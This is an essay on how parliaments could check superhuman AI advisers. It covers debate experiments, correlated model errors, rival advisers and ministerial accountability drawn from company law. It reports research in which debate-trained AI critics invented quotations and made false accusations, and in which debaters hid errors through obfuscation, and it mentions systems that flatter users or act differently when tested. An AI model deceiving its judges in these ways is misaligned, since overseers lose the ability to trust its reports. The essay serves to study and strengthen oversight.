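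A member of the committee can ask for the study and see whether it left out business owners. This takes no knowledge of tax theory and is much easier than checking 400 pages. But even if the study did leave them out, that doesn't show that $e$ is 0.5. Other studies will give other figures, and deciding which to believe takes expertise the committee lacks. The debate found the disputed step, but the committee can't check it as easily as it can divide 51 by 3.

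### What happens when judges hear both sides

The 2018 experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two AI debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a simple image-recognition program, saw only six pixels. When the pixels were random, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. When the debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one honest and one trying to mislead the judge, accuracy rose to 88.9%. Accuracy was only 74.4% when the dishonest debater didn't have to name a digit in advance. A committee should likewise make both advisers submit their figures before the hearing, so that neither can change them when challenged.

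Researchers then tried debates about short stories that the judge could not read. Julian Michael describes some of them in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, including one in which he and his colleagues hired members of New York University's debate team. Judges did significantly better with two debaters than with a single adviser who was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weaker AI judges on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judges could see the whole problem, and found smaller gains. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the earlier benefit came from finding evidence in the hidden text, not from checking arguments better.

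Elasky and colleagues had one AI system solve a programming or logic problem and another, the critic, say whether the solution was right. A weaker system then judged the solution. In three of five combinations of models, hearing from the critic as well as the solver raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100. In the other two, the critic made no difference. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

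The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its criticism. In one of the unsuccessful combinations, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, because it tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. Tired legislators could easily do the same. Letting the two sides reply to each other added no measurable benefit, so a committee might get most of the value from one good written critique.

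Human judges often have opinions before a debate starts. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, which was wrong half the time, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. People with mainstream views were right 71% of the time after a debate and 56% after hearing one adviser. The sceptics also did better with debate (69% against 64%), but this difference could be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues also found that debate had an advantage on claims about climate change.

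The results for single advisers should worry any minister who consults only one system. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer, only about half of the people who had started with the right answer kept it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, with 507 people and ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants started with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser again did not improve it. This is good evidence that debate helps, but 57.6% is still not far above the 50% expected from a coin toss.

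When people judged the debate separately and then voted, their groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, and it reached 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted for more. Discussing the debate before voting did not improve accuracy further. A committee could copy this method by recording each member's verdict before any discussion, although members who vote on party instructions would contribute much less independent judgment.

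A busy committee might prefer to let another AI system judge the debate. Carro and colleagues found that this was risky. When judging, GPT-5.2 became more accurate with debate, rising from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

### Looking for the point of disagreement

Advisers can also try to settle their differences. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, compared this approach with ordinary debate on 620 difficult exam questions on which two strong AI systems disagreed and exactly one was right. In ordinary debate, each system defended its first answer. In the collaborative method, both looked for the premise or step that caused the disagreement and could change their answers. A weaker AI judge was right 62.1% of the time with the collaborative method and 49.2% with ordinary debate.

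Two other results make this less impressive. The judge was right 57.0% of the time when the systems argued without answering each other, and the stronger system in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on its own. A ministry that knew from track records which system was stronger would have done slightly better by following it. In the groups for which Jiang and colleagues report the judge's choices, the judge also accepted the systems' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so it provided almost no independent check when they agreed.

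Jiang and colleagues assume the advisers are generally honest. Parliament can't, and should be wary when two systems reach an agreement nobody else can check. But it could still ask them to write down what they agree on and exactly where they disagree, then question them about the disagreement. Stronger judges did slightly better with ordinary debate than with the cooperative method, which suggests that opposing arguments are more useful to people who can follow them.

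### What the judge can check

Judges in these experiments usually had something firmer to go on than the debaters' confidence.

| Experiment | Judge | Comparison | With debate | What the judge could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (Irving and colleagues) | Simple AI | 59.4% with random pixels | 88.9% | Pixels the debaters could not fake |
| COVID-19 claims (Rahman and colleagues) | People | 60.0% with one adviser | 70.1% | Arguments that cited sources |
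| Little-known technologies (Carro and colleagues) | People | 48.8% with one adviser | 57.6% | Mainly whether short arguments were consistent |
| Programming and logic (Elasky and colleagues) | Weaker AI | One adviser | 7 to 16 points better in three combinations, no better in two | Whether an answer worked on an example |
| Expert exam questions (Jiang and colleagues) | Weaker AI | 57.0% with two separate advisers | 49.2%, or 62.1% when they sought the crux | The reasoning, though the judge mostly accepted what the advisers agreed |

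Someone judging a debate over a policy forecast can rarely check anything as concrete as a pixel or a failed test case, because the policy's results don't exist yet. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a study of debates about stories the judges couldn't read, warns that debate may work differently on political or ethical questions. Michael gives a long report on public policy as an example of work that people would struggle to assess.

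Irving and colleagues foresaw part of the difficulty. Focusing on one disputed step works perfectly when the parts of an answer combine in a simple way, as when the amounts that different households will pay are added together. Evidence about how people will react to a tax doesn't combine so simply. A dozen weak studies can together make a strong case even though each has an obvious flaw, so a debater could discredit a sound conclusion by attacking one study. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters say how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the stated confidence is too high.

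Debate can also fail when a forecast depends on many chance events. Suppose a dishonest adviser defends a forecast of economic collapse by predicting a setback in each of eight consecutive quarters. If each setback has a one-in-five chance, the rival can't call any single one implausible. But if they are independent, the chance of all eight is about one in 390,000. A committee that examined only one quarter would miss this. Irving and colleagues left open how to debate a process with so much randomness.

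Even a truthful debate wouldn't settle how much parliament should make pensioners pay. Michael rejects the idea that a truthful AI could simply tell people the right thing to do, because people value different things and are often wrong about what they want. A debater also needs to know someone's values to judge which arguments matter to them.

### Arguments that are too long or too persuasive

A dishonest debater can also hide a mistake by spreading it out. Suppose the ministry's adviser divides its forecast into 10,000 small groups of taxpayers and overstates the revenue from each by £200,000. The total is £2 billion too high, but no single figure looks wrong. The rival may know that the total is wrong but be unable to show the committee a bad step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, discusses a general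 form of this problem, in which a debater breaks an easy question into parts that nobody can solve. The problem had already appeared, unplanned, in earlier experiments. The paper's new debate rules, which no longer let the opponent choose which part to challenge, reduce the problem but have limitations.

*Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines a format that resembles what politicians already do. The 2018 proposal was much stricter, and a debater who abandoned one line of argument for another lost. Politicians often change the subject, so the chair of a hearing would have to enforce such a rule against both advisers and members.

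Training systems to win debates might also make them better at misleading people. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an AI critic arguing before a deliberately weakened judge routinely invented quotations or falsely claimed that the other system had misread the question. These tactics easily swayed the judge, but results improved when the other system could reply. This partly conflicts with Elasky and colleagues' finding that replies add nothing, though their critic had not been trained to win. A committee should therefore always allow one reply and have its staff check every quotation.

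Some of the evidence on persuasion is encouraging. In the experiments with hidden stories, judges became more accurate as the debaters became better at winning, though this probably depended on the judges seeing genuine quotations from the story. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), the judge's results depended mainly on its own general ability, not the debaters'. But Elasky and colleagues note that every method in that research, including debate, succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that people's own biases can cause systematic errors when they supervise AI. A member who already wants the tax cut may therefore side with whichever adviser supports it.

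### When both advisers make the same mistake

Debate is least useful when neither adviser notices an error. Suppose that each adviser gives the wrong answer to 10% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the chance is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is each adviser's error rate. With a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong 6.4% of the time.

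The table shows how this affects a committee that accepts the advisers' advice when they agree and, when they disagree, hears a debate and picks the right side 75% of the time.

| Correlation of errors | Both advisers wrong | Advisers disagree | Committee wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 18.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 12.6% | 6.9% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 7.2% | 8.2% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 1.8% | 9.6% |

With a correlation of 0.6 between the advisers' errors, the second adviser lowers the committee's error rate only from 10% to 8.2%. Even a committee that judged every debate perfectly would be wrong 6.4% of the time. The correlation also makes agreement less reliable, since advisers who agree are wrong about once in 15 cases, compared with about once in 80 if their errors were independent.

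Real AI systems share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. That range comes from other research, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large. The 0.77 can't be used directly in the formula above, because it is based on how far forecasts were from the outcome, not whether answers were right or wrong. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, because when something happens that every forecaster reasonably considered unlikely, all their forecasts are wrong in the same direction.

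*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was substantially higher for models that shared a developer or a basic design, so Parliament should get its rival adviser from a different company. Because the rate was also substantially higher for accurate models, Parliament can't expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

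Ordering one system to oppose the other helps only partly. The opposing system will look for flaws it would otherwise have ignored, but it can't point out flaws it can't detect. Jiang and colleagues also cite evidence that models argue more effectively for what they already believe.

A human economist might be a better rival than a second AI, even if the economist is wrong more often. Suppose an economist is wrong 20% of the time, and the economist's errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with the AI adviser's. Both advisers would be wrong on 4.4% of questions, compared with 6.4% for two AIs. But they would disagree on about 21% of questions, so the committee would have to judge many more debates. The economist is the better choice only if the committee picks the right side at least 86% of the time, well above what people achieved when they judged debates about COVID-19 or little-known technologies.

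The British Parliament had a similar problem over Iraq, when the two front benches could debate at length without exposing the error they shared.

### Science courts and opposition experts

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed what became known as the science court. Scientists on opposite sides of a technical dispute would present evidence and cross-examine each other. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields, who could follow the arguments but had no stake in them. They would rule only on the facts and leave policy to politicians. A US presidential advisory group supported testing the idea in 1976, but no government ever set up a full science court. Minnesota's governor offered one to farmers fighting a power line, but the two sides could not agree on its terms.

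Kantrowitz's choice of judges would have reduced the verification gap, since a chemist can learn enough physics to follow a dispute between physicists. Even human experts may be unable to learn enough to follow a dispute between superhuman AI advisers. The strict separation of facts from values would also be hard to maintain when the analysis itself includes judgments about which mistakes are worse.

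The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk revived the idea in *Politics and Expertise* (2021), with a jury of ordinary citizens in place of the scientists. Her jury would hear experts argue against each other and then consider what to do as well as what is true. This makes the value judgments explicit, as they should be, but citizens are less able than scientists to judge the technical questions. A parliamentary committee would be somewhere between the two. Its members have a right to make the value judgments, and their staff can at least check citations.

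Legislatures already pay for rival human experts. In the US House of Representatives, the minority party can choose up to a third of a committee's professional staff. British opposition parties have received public money for their parliamentary work since 1975, and they can spend it on research. An opposition would probably need its own AI to scrutinise a superhuman adviser's work in the same way.

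### Choosing, paying for and instructing the rivals

A government that chose both advisers could pick a weak rival to its own, so the opposition should choose the rival, as it already chooses its own researchers. The two systems also need to be about equally capable. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger debater may be able to lie in ways the other can't refute. For the same reason, the opposition's adviser needs the same data and as much computing time as the government's.

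Parliament should pay for the rival AI adviser from its own budget, since a minister who controlled the money could cut it after an embarrassing hearing. AI companies might offer their systems free to influence legislation or win government contracts, and parliament would be wise to refuse. Small parties are harder to provide for, but the parliamentary library could run a shared service that keeps each party's questions confidential.

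The instructions matter as much as the choice of system. If an opposition tells its adviser to attack every bill, as it will be tempted to do, the objections give no information about whether a bill is good. If 30% of bills contain a serious error and the adviser objects to every bill, an objection leaves the chance of an error at 30%. If it objects to 80% of the bad bills and only 20% of the good ones, an objection raises the chance to 63%, and its approval lowers it to about 10%. The critic that Elasky and colleagues tested could agree with the original answer. Parliament could run its own critic that is also free to agree, alongside the opposition's adviser, and publish the instructions for all the systems.

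Someone also has to decide which disputes the members hear. Rahman and colleagues' debates took about 11 minutes each, on short factual claims. At that rate, a committee would need about 55 hours to hear 300 disputes about one tax bill, and few committees have that much time. If the government chose the disputes, it could fill the hearing with the ones it expected to win. Letting the opposition choose half of them, and drawing a few others at random, would make a weak assumption harder to hide.

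## Should politicians answer for their choice of AI adviser?

A committee that can't tell which AI adviser is right about a tax reform can still ask the finance minister how the ministry came to rely on one of them. Parliament could hold leaders responsible for how they chose, tested and instructed an adviser, and for whether they replaced it when it did badly. Members could ask who ran the tests or who ignored a warning without knowing any tax theory.

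### Responsibility for an earlier choice

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but people still blame the driver for choosing to drink before driving. Philosophers call this tracing: responsibility for something a person couldn't control is traced back to an earlier choice that they could control. When the finance minister signs the tax bill, nobody in the ministry can say whether the 400 pages are right. But months earlier, the minister could have ordered more tests of the AI system or picked a different one.

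Tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice works only if the person controlled that choice and could foresee roughly what kind of harm might follow. A driver whose drink somebody spiked fails the first condition. Any minister can foresee that an untested adviser may give bad advice, even though none could predict that it would misjudge how business owners react to one tax bracket. That general foresight is probably enough, since a drunk driver doesn't have to foresee which pedestrian they will hit to be responsible.

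Finally, the harm has to result from the earlier choice. If careful testing would have led the ministry to the same adviser, the minister's carelessness didn't cause the failure. Parliament could still punish the carelessness, just as courts punish drunk drivers who get home safely, but it shouldn't blame the minister for the lost revenue.

Choosing an AI adviser may also settle most of the political questions before it gives any advice. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) describes an imaginary city that lets an AI system coordinate traffic, policing and budgets. Investment gradually moves to richer neighbourhoods, although no single decision looks wrong and officials still review the results. Santoro argues that the decisive judgments came when somebody set the system's objectives and authorised its use, so reviewing its output comes too late.

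### What company law asks of directors

Company directors often approve things they can't evaluate, such as a chemist's safety report or a bank's valuation. About two-thirds of the 500 largest US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where section 141(e) of the *General Corporation Law* fully protects directors who rely in good faith on company records or on information from officers, employees and board committees. It also protects reliance on outside experts, if the expert was selected with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence.

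Directors don't have to understand the expert's reasoning, but each condition rules out a kind of negligence. The expert must be competent on the question at hand, so a tax lawyer's view on factory safety gives directors no protection. Reasonable care in selection means someone checked the expert's qualifications before hiring them. Good faith is the most important condition and the hardest to define, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018). At a minimum, directors can't claim good faith if they knew the advice was unreliable.

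The best-known case in which directors lost this protection is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). Jerome Van Gorkom, the head of the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, was close to retirement and wanted to sell it. He suggested $55 a share to a buyer he knew socially. He had calculated what a buyer could finance but had not worked out what the company was worth. He then called a board meeting for the next day without telling most directors what it was about.

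On 20 September 1980, the board approved the sale in about two hours, after a 20-minute talk by Van Gorkom. The directors had no documents, and he didn't tell them that he had proposed the price himself. The chief financial officer said that $55 was at the beginning of the range of fair prices, but that his studies were not a valuation. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party for the opening of the opera season, though neither he nor any other director had read it.

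The directors argued that section 141(e) protected them because they had relied on what the two officers told them. The court disagreed and found the directors grossly negligent. Van Gorkom knew too little about the agreement for his talk to count as a report on it, and the financial officer had answered a different question. Reliance had to be in good faith, "not blind", and the directors would have discovered how little the officers knew by asking a few reasonable questions.

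The judges did not need to know the right price to reach this conclusion, which makes the case a promising model for parliament. They asked what the directors could have found out on the day. The price of $55 was far above the market price of about $38, but the directors still needed a proper valuation to support it. Holders of 69.9% of the shares later voted for the sale, but this did not excuse the directors because the board had not told shareholders everything important before they voted. By the same reasoning, a finance minister couldn't excuse careless use of an AI adviser by winning an election in which voters didn't know about it.

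However, the standard proved hard to keep. Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom (Del. 1985)* describes the case as the only one in which Delaware courts held directors without a conflict of interest financially liable for a lack of care. Insurance premiums for directors rose sharply, and the legislature let companies remove this liability in their charters, which is now standard practice. A Delaware court would probably not impose liability on the same facts today. Politicians write the laws, and they would have at least as much reason to weaken a rule that applied to themselves.

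### When the expert is an AI system

Section 141(e) doesn't clearly cover advice from AI. Mojica (2026), in *AI In The C-Suite*, notes that the protection for outside experts applies to a "person", and that every case so far has involved information from humans. An AI system has no professional licence to lose and can't testify under oath. An article on Mondaq concludes that a board has to rely on the people who use and validate the system. Mojica also asks whether directors are protected if the human expert they consult has relied on AI, which is not yet clear in law.

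Goodwin's *Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* (2026) notes that directors can question a human expert, who has duties to meet and a career at stake, but that an AI tool offers no such assurance. It advises directors to learn the tool's limitations, test its output and treat it as one input among several. It adds that directors who use AI to question the company's records depend less on how managers present them. Members of parliament could gain in the same way.

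A recent case shows how instructions to an adviser can reveal what the person giving them wants. The games company Krafton had agreed to pay up to $250 million extra for a studio it had bought if the studio did well. Fortune (2026) reports that Krafton's chief executive came to regret the deal and asked ChatGPT for a "takeover" strategy. He ignored his colleagues' warnings, and his conversations with the chatbot became exhibits at the trial, according to Zuckerman Spaeder's *How a Chatbot Broke Up a Corporate Marriage*. *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* (Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, 2026) explains that in March 2026 the court found Krafton had breached the contract and gave the studio's chief executive his job back. The case was about a contract, not section 141(e), but the judge could tell what Krafton's chief executive wanted by reading what he had typed,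 and didn't have to decide whether ChatGPT was a good strategist.

### Questions for a minister

A parliamentary committee could turn the conditions from company law into questions for the finance minister.

| What the committee wants to know | Question | An answer that should worry members |
|---|---|---|
| Good faith | Who warned you about this system, and what did you do? | "We couldn't hold up the bill." |
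| Competence | What shows that it can predict the effects of tax reforms? | "It's excellent at forecasting elections." |
| Careful selection | Which other systems did you test, and who ran the tests? | "The developer sent us its results." |
| Relevance | What exactly did you ask it? | "To make the case for eleven brackets." |
| Reasonable inquiry | What did you do when your economists predicted a smaller gain? | "We asked the adviser, and it sent 400 pages." |
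| Replacement | What would make you stop using it? | "We'd know it when we saw it." |

The question about replacement goes beyond section 141(e), which concerns reliance at the time of a decision. It is worth adding because a ministry uses an AI adviser for years. The developer may update the adviser many times in that period, so a minister who chose well in January could be relying on a different system by June.

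### How can a layperson choose well?

These questions make sense only if a minister who knows little about AI or tax can tell a good adviser from a bad one. In 2001, the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who assess experts, signs of self-interest and the experts' track records.

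Arguments are the least useful evidence for choosing an AI adviser. Goldman accepted that laypeople often can't assess an expert's argument directly, but thought they could sometimes see which expert answers objections better. Even when wrong, a superhuman adviser could answer any objection quickly and fluently. A minister would probably learn more from watching the adviser debate an equally capable rival than from a developer's demonstration.

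Agreement among experts helps only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman's example of worthless agreement is a guru whose followers repeat whatever the guru believes. Ten copies of one AI system agree in much the same way, and even systems from different companies tend to share errors.

Appraisals by other experts are more promising. An evaluator who can't predict tax revenue may still discover that a system flatters its users or behaves differently during tests. But the minister then has to choose the evaluator, which raises the same problem. Appointing an in-house expert has its own risks. The D&O Diary's *AI and Corporate Governance* (2026) reports a warning that directors with AI expertise may have investments in the industry or ties to its suppliers, and that their colleagues may defer to them and stop learning about AI. A ministry could reduce the risk by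 using two evaluators paid by different organisations and having ministers question them separately.

A developer's interests are the easiest evidence for a layperson to judge, because anyone can see who owns a company or what it wants from the government without technical knowledge. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, expects many groups to claim they are building truthful AI, and worries that it may be too hard to identify the ones that are. He also notes that AI companies have a strong incentive to make their systems play down catastrophic risks from AI. A finance minister should be especially careful about AI advice on taxing data centres. But a developer with no stake in a question can still build an incompetent adviser.

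Track records are probably the best evidence of an adviser's reliability. Goldman observed that a layperson who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still watch for the predicted eclipse. A layperson can also compare a revenue forecast with the actual revenue, and an independent scoring body could keep the record. A minister choosing an adviser for ordinary budget forecasts could do reasonably well by checking its record and who profits. Without a relevant record, as in an unfamiliar crisis, the minister would have to rely on weaker evidence.

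### Is the vetting any easier to check?

The proposal partly just moves the problem, because a parliament that can't evaluate the advice may not be able to evaluate a technical report on the adviser's reliability either. Members can easily find out that nobody ran any tests, as the court in *Van Gorkom* found that nobody had asked about the price. They will find it much harder to tell a good test from a mediocre one, especially if the system can recognise both as tests.

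Mojica gives an example of how lenient the standard could be. If a company's board installs an AI system to flag illegal kickbacks and it catches only 40% of them, the directors may still escape liability because they had a system of some kind. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) takes a stricter view of the same area of law, arguing that directors needn't understand how a model works but must make a good-faith effort to validate and supervise it. Parliament could go further by setting a minimum standard in advance. For example, a ministry might have to show that an adviser beat its own economists on 200 past forecasts that could not have been in the system's training data, so that members could check the score without having to judge the system's method.

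### Explanations that increase dependence

Requiring ministers to explain their AI systems can also backfire. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk examines a common way of explaining an algorithm's decisions, the counterfactual explanation, which shows people what would have changed the result, such as having more savings when they applied for a residence permit. This helps them get the permit next time, but they have to take the advice on authority, which gives whoever runs the system more power over them. An AI adviser could put a minister in the same position by explaining that a reform would meet its revenue target if pensioners lost one tax credit. The minister would know how to meet the target without knowing whether that was the best credit to cut.

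The other approach, transparency, means disclosing how the model works. Ordinary citizens can't use this information without help, and officials often can't either, so governments hire experts to interpret it, sometimes from the company that built the system. Pamuk argues that these unelected experts gain power over both officials and the public. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania was unusually open about an algorithm that estimates children's risk of harm at home, publishing data and methods and commissioning outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool is biased, and in Pamuk's view county officials have not publicly justified the trade-offs they made.

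Pamuk would instead make officials justify the whole system in terms the public can argue about: what they told it to aim for, how well it achieves that, and who gains and loses. When the pandemic prevented exams in 2020, the British government used an algorithm to assign school-leaving grades, and almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected. The government explained that it had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep results close to past averages. People could then see how those aims disadvantaged good students at large state schools, and they protested. The head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department both resigned.

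This case is good evidence that the public can judge a system by its aims and effects. It is less encouraging about whether politicians will be held responsible, because the two people who resigned were officials, even though the regulator had developed the algorithm on the education secretary's instructions. The effects were also easy to see, since each student could compare an expected grade with the one they received. The effects of a tax reform are harder to see, and the best estimate of who will lose out may come from the AI adviser itself.

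### Human oversight as a shield

Governments often promise that a person will review an AI system's recommendations. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that most research contradicts their central assumption, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. People tend to follow incorrect recommendations and overrule correct ones. London police thought a live facial recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they actually were. Explaining an algorithm's recommendations can make this worse by increasing people's trust in bad ones.

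Green also argues that such policies move the blame from the people who chose a system to the staff who operate it. Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work and said the technology hadn't failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the suppliers should have answered for the decision to use the system. A finance minister could similarly blame a junior economist for approving an AI adviser's forecast.

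Most of this evidence concerns staff who use risk scores and similar tools in individual cases, so it may not apply fully to ministers considering a bill. But it suggests that a committee shouldn't accept "an official reviewed it" as proof of care. Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, show by experiment that people can supervise it, and then get public approval. If the finance ministry's economists caught only two of ten deliberately flawed forecasts in such an experiment, the minister would have no excuse for relying on their review.

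### Few suppliers and hidden contracts

Politicians can be held responsible for their choice of AI adviser only if they have alternatives. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?*, describe what happened when Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department declared the company a supply chain risk, and the government banned its products but allowed six months to phase them out. Claude also runs inside products from Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon that federal agencies use. A minister who switched AI advisers might therefore end up with the same model under a different name.

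It would be unfair to blame ministers for a market with only three or four serious suppliers, but they do control the adviser's instructions, which decisions it helps with, and whether the ministry keeps enough economists to manage without it. Parliament can ask whether the contract lets the government leave and whether anyone has rehearsed doing so. Goodwin and Salem want governments to develop their own AI tools in the long run, most urgently for national security. A government model would probably be weaker than the best commercial ones, but it could still give a ministry something to fall back on.

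Officials also make policy through contracts, without much public attention. Goodwin and Salem argue that as AI takes on more decisions, the important choice is how officials configure the system, which they settle mainly when they buy it. New US regulations normally require public notice and a chance to comment, but procurement lacks many of these safeguards. If the finance ministry's contract requires the adviser to maximise revenue in the second year, the ministry has made a choice about taxes that parliament never debated.

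Parliament can open these choices to scrutiny by publishing the objectives in such contracts and voting on the most important ones. Santoro would require suppliers to show, before they win a contract, how their systems keep to limits that legislators and officials have set. Congress has already intervened in procurement through a 2019 defence law that restricts what the government may buy from certain Chinese companies. Voting on every contract and update would take far too long, so parliament would have to concentrate on advisers that influence major bills and on updates that change their objectives.

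### Judging the choice or judging the results

A minister with a thick file of test results could use it to excuse almost any failure. The file might also make weak advice more persuasive, as the intelligence committee's name did for the British dossier on Iraq. The alternative is strict responsibility, under which a minister loses office if their policy fails badly, however carefully they chose the adviser.

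A simple calculation shows what each rule would encourage. Suppose ministers who vet their adviser carefully succeed 75% of the time and careless ones 72%. Under strict responsibility, a minister loses their job after any failure. Under responsibility for the choice, an inquiry follows each failure, and the minister loses their job only if it finds carelessness. Suppose a good inquiry finds carelessness in 80% of careless ministers, but also wrongly finds it in 10% of careful ones.

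| Rule | Careful minister loses office | Careless minister loses office | Penalty for carelessness (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict responsibility for results | 25% | 28% | 3 |
| Good inquiry after every failure | 2.5% | 22.4% | 19.9 |
| Good inquiry after every failure and one success in five | 4.0% | 33.9% | 29.9 |
| Poor inquiry that blames 30% of ministers, careful or not | 7.5% | 8.4% | 0.9 |

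Strict responsibility does little to reward careful vetting in this example, because most failures would have happened anyway. It mainly deters ministers from trying anything that might fail, and is unfair to careful ministers who are unlucky. Judging the choice gives ministers a much stronger reason to be careful if inquiries can tell careful ministers from careless ones. If they can't, judging the choice protects nearly all ministers and works even less well than strict responsibility. Investigating some successes also helps, because otherwise a careless minister escapes questions 72% of the time.

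Judging ministers only on their choice of adviser has drawbacks even when the inquiries are good. Nobody would lose their job over nine out of ten failures under careful ministers, which may seem unfair to people who lost money or work because of those failures. Ministers might also choose whichever system everyone else uses, since that is the easiest choice to defend, and different parts of the government would then make the same mistakes. Strict responsibility at least gives ministers a reason to take useful precautions that no committee would notice.

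Parliament could combine the two by letting a bad result trigger the inquiry and making the minister prove that the choice was careful. To keep records of a careful choice from becoming an excuse, the minister should have to state beforehand what would count as failure and when the ministry would stop using the adviser. If the minister promised to suspend it after two revenue forecasts in a row missed by more than 5%, and then kept using it after a third such miss, no amount of earlier testing would be a good defence. A new minister who inherits an adviser should have some time, perhaps six months, to approve it again or replace it before having to answer for it.
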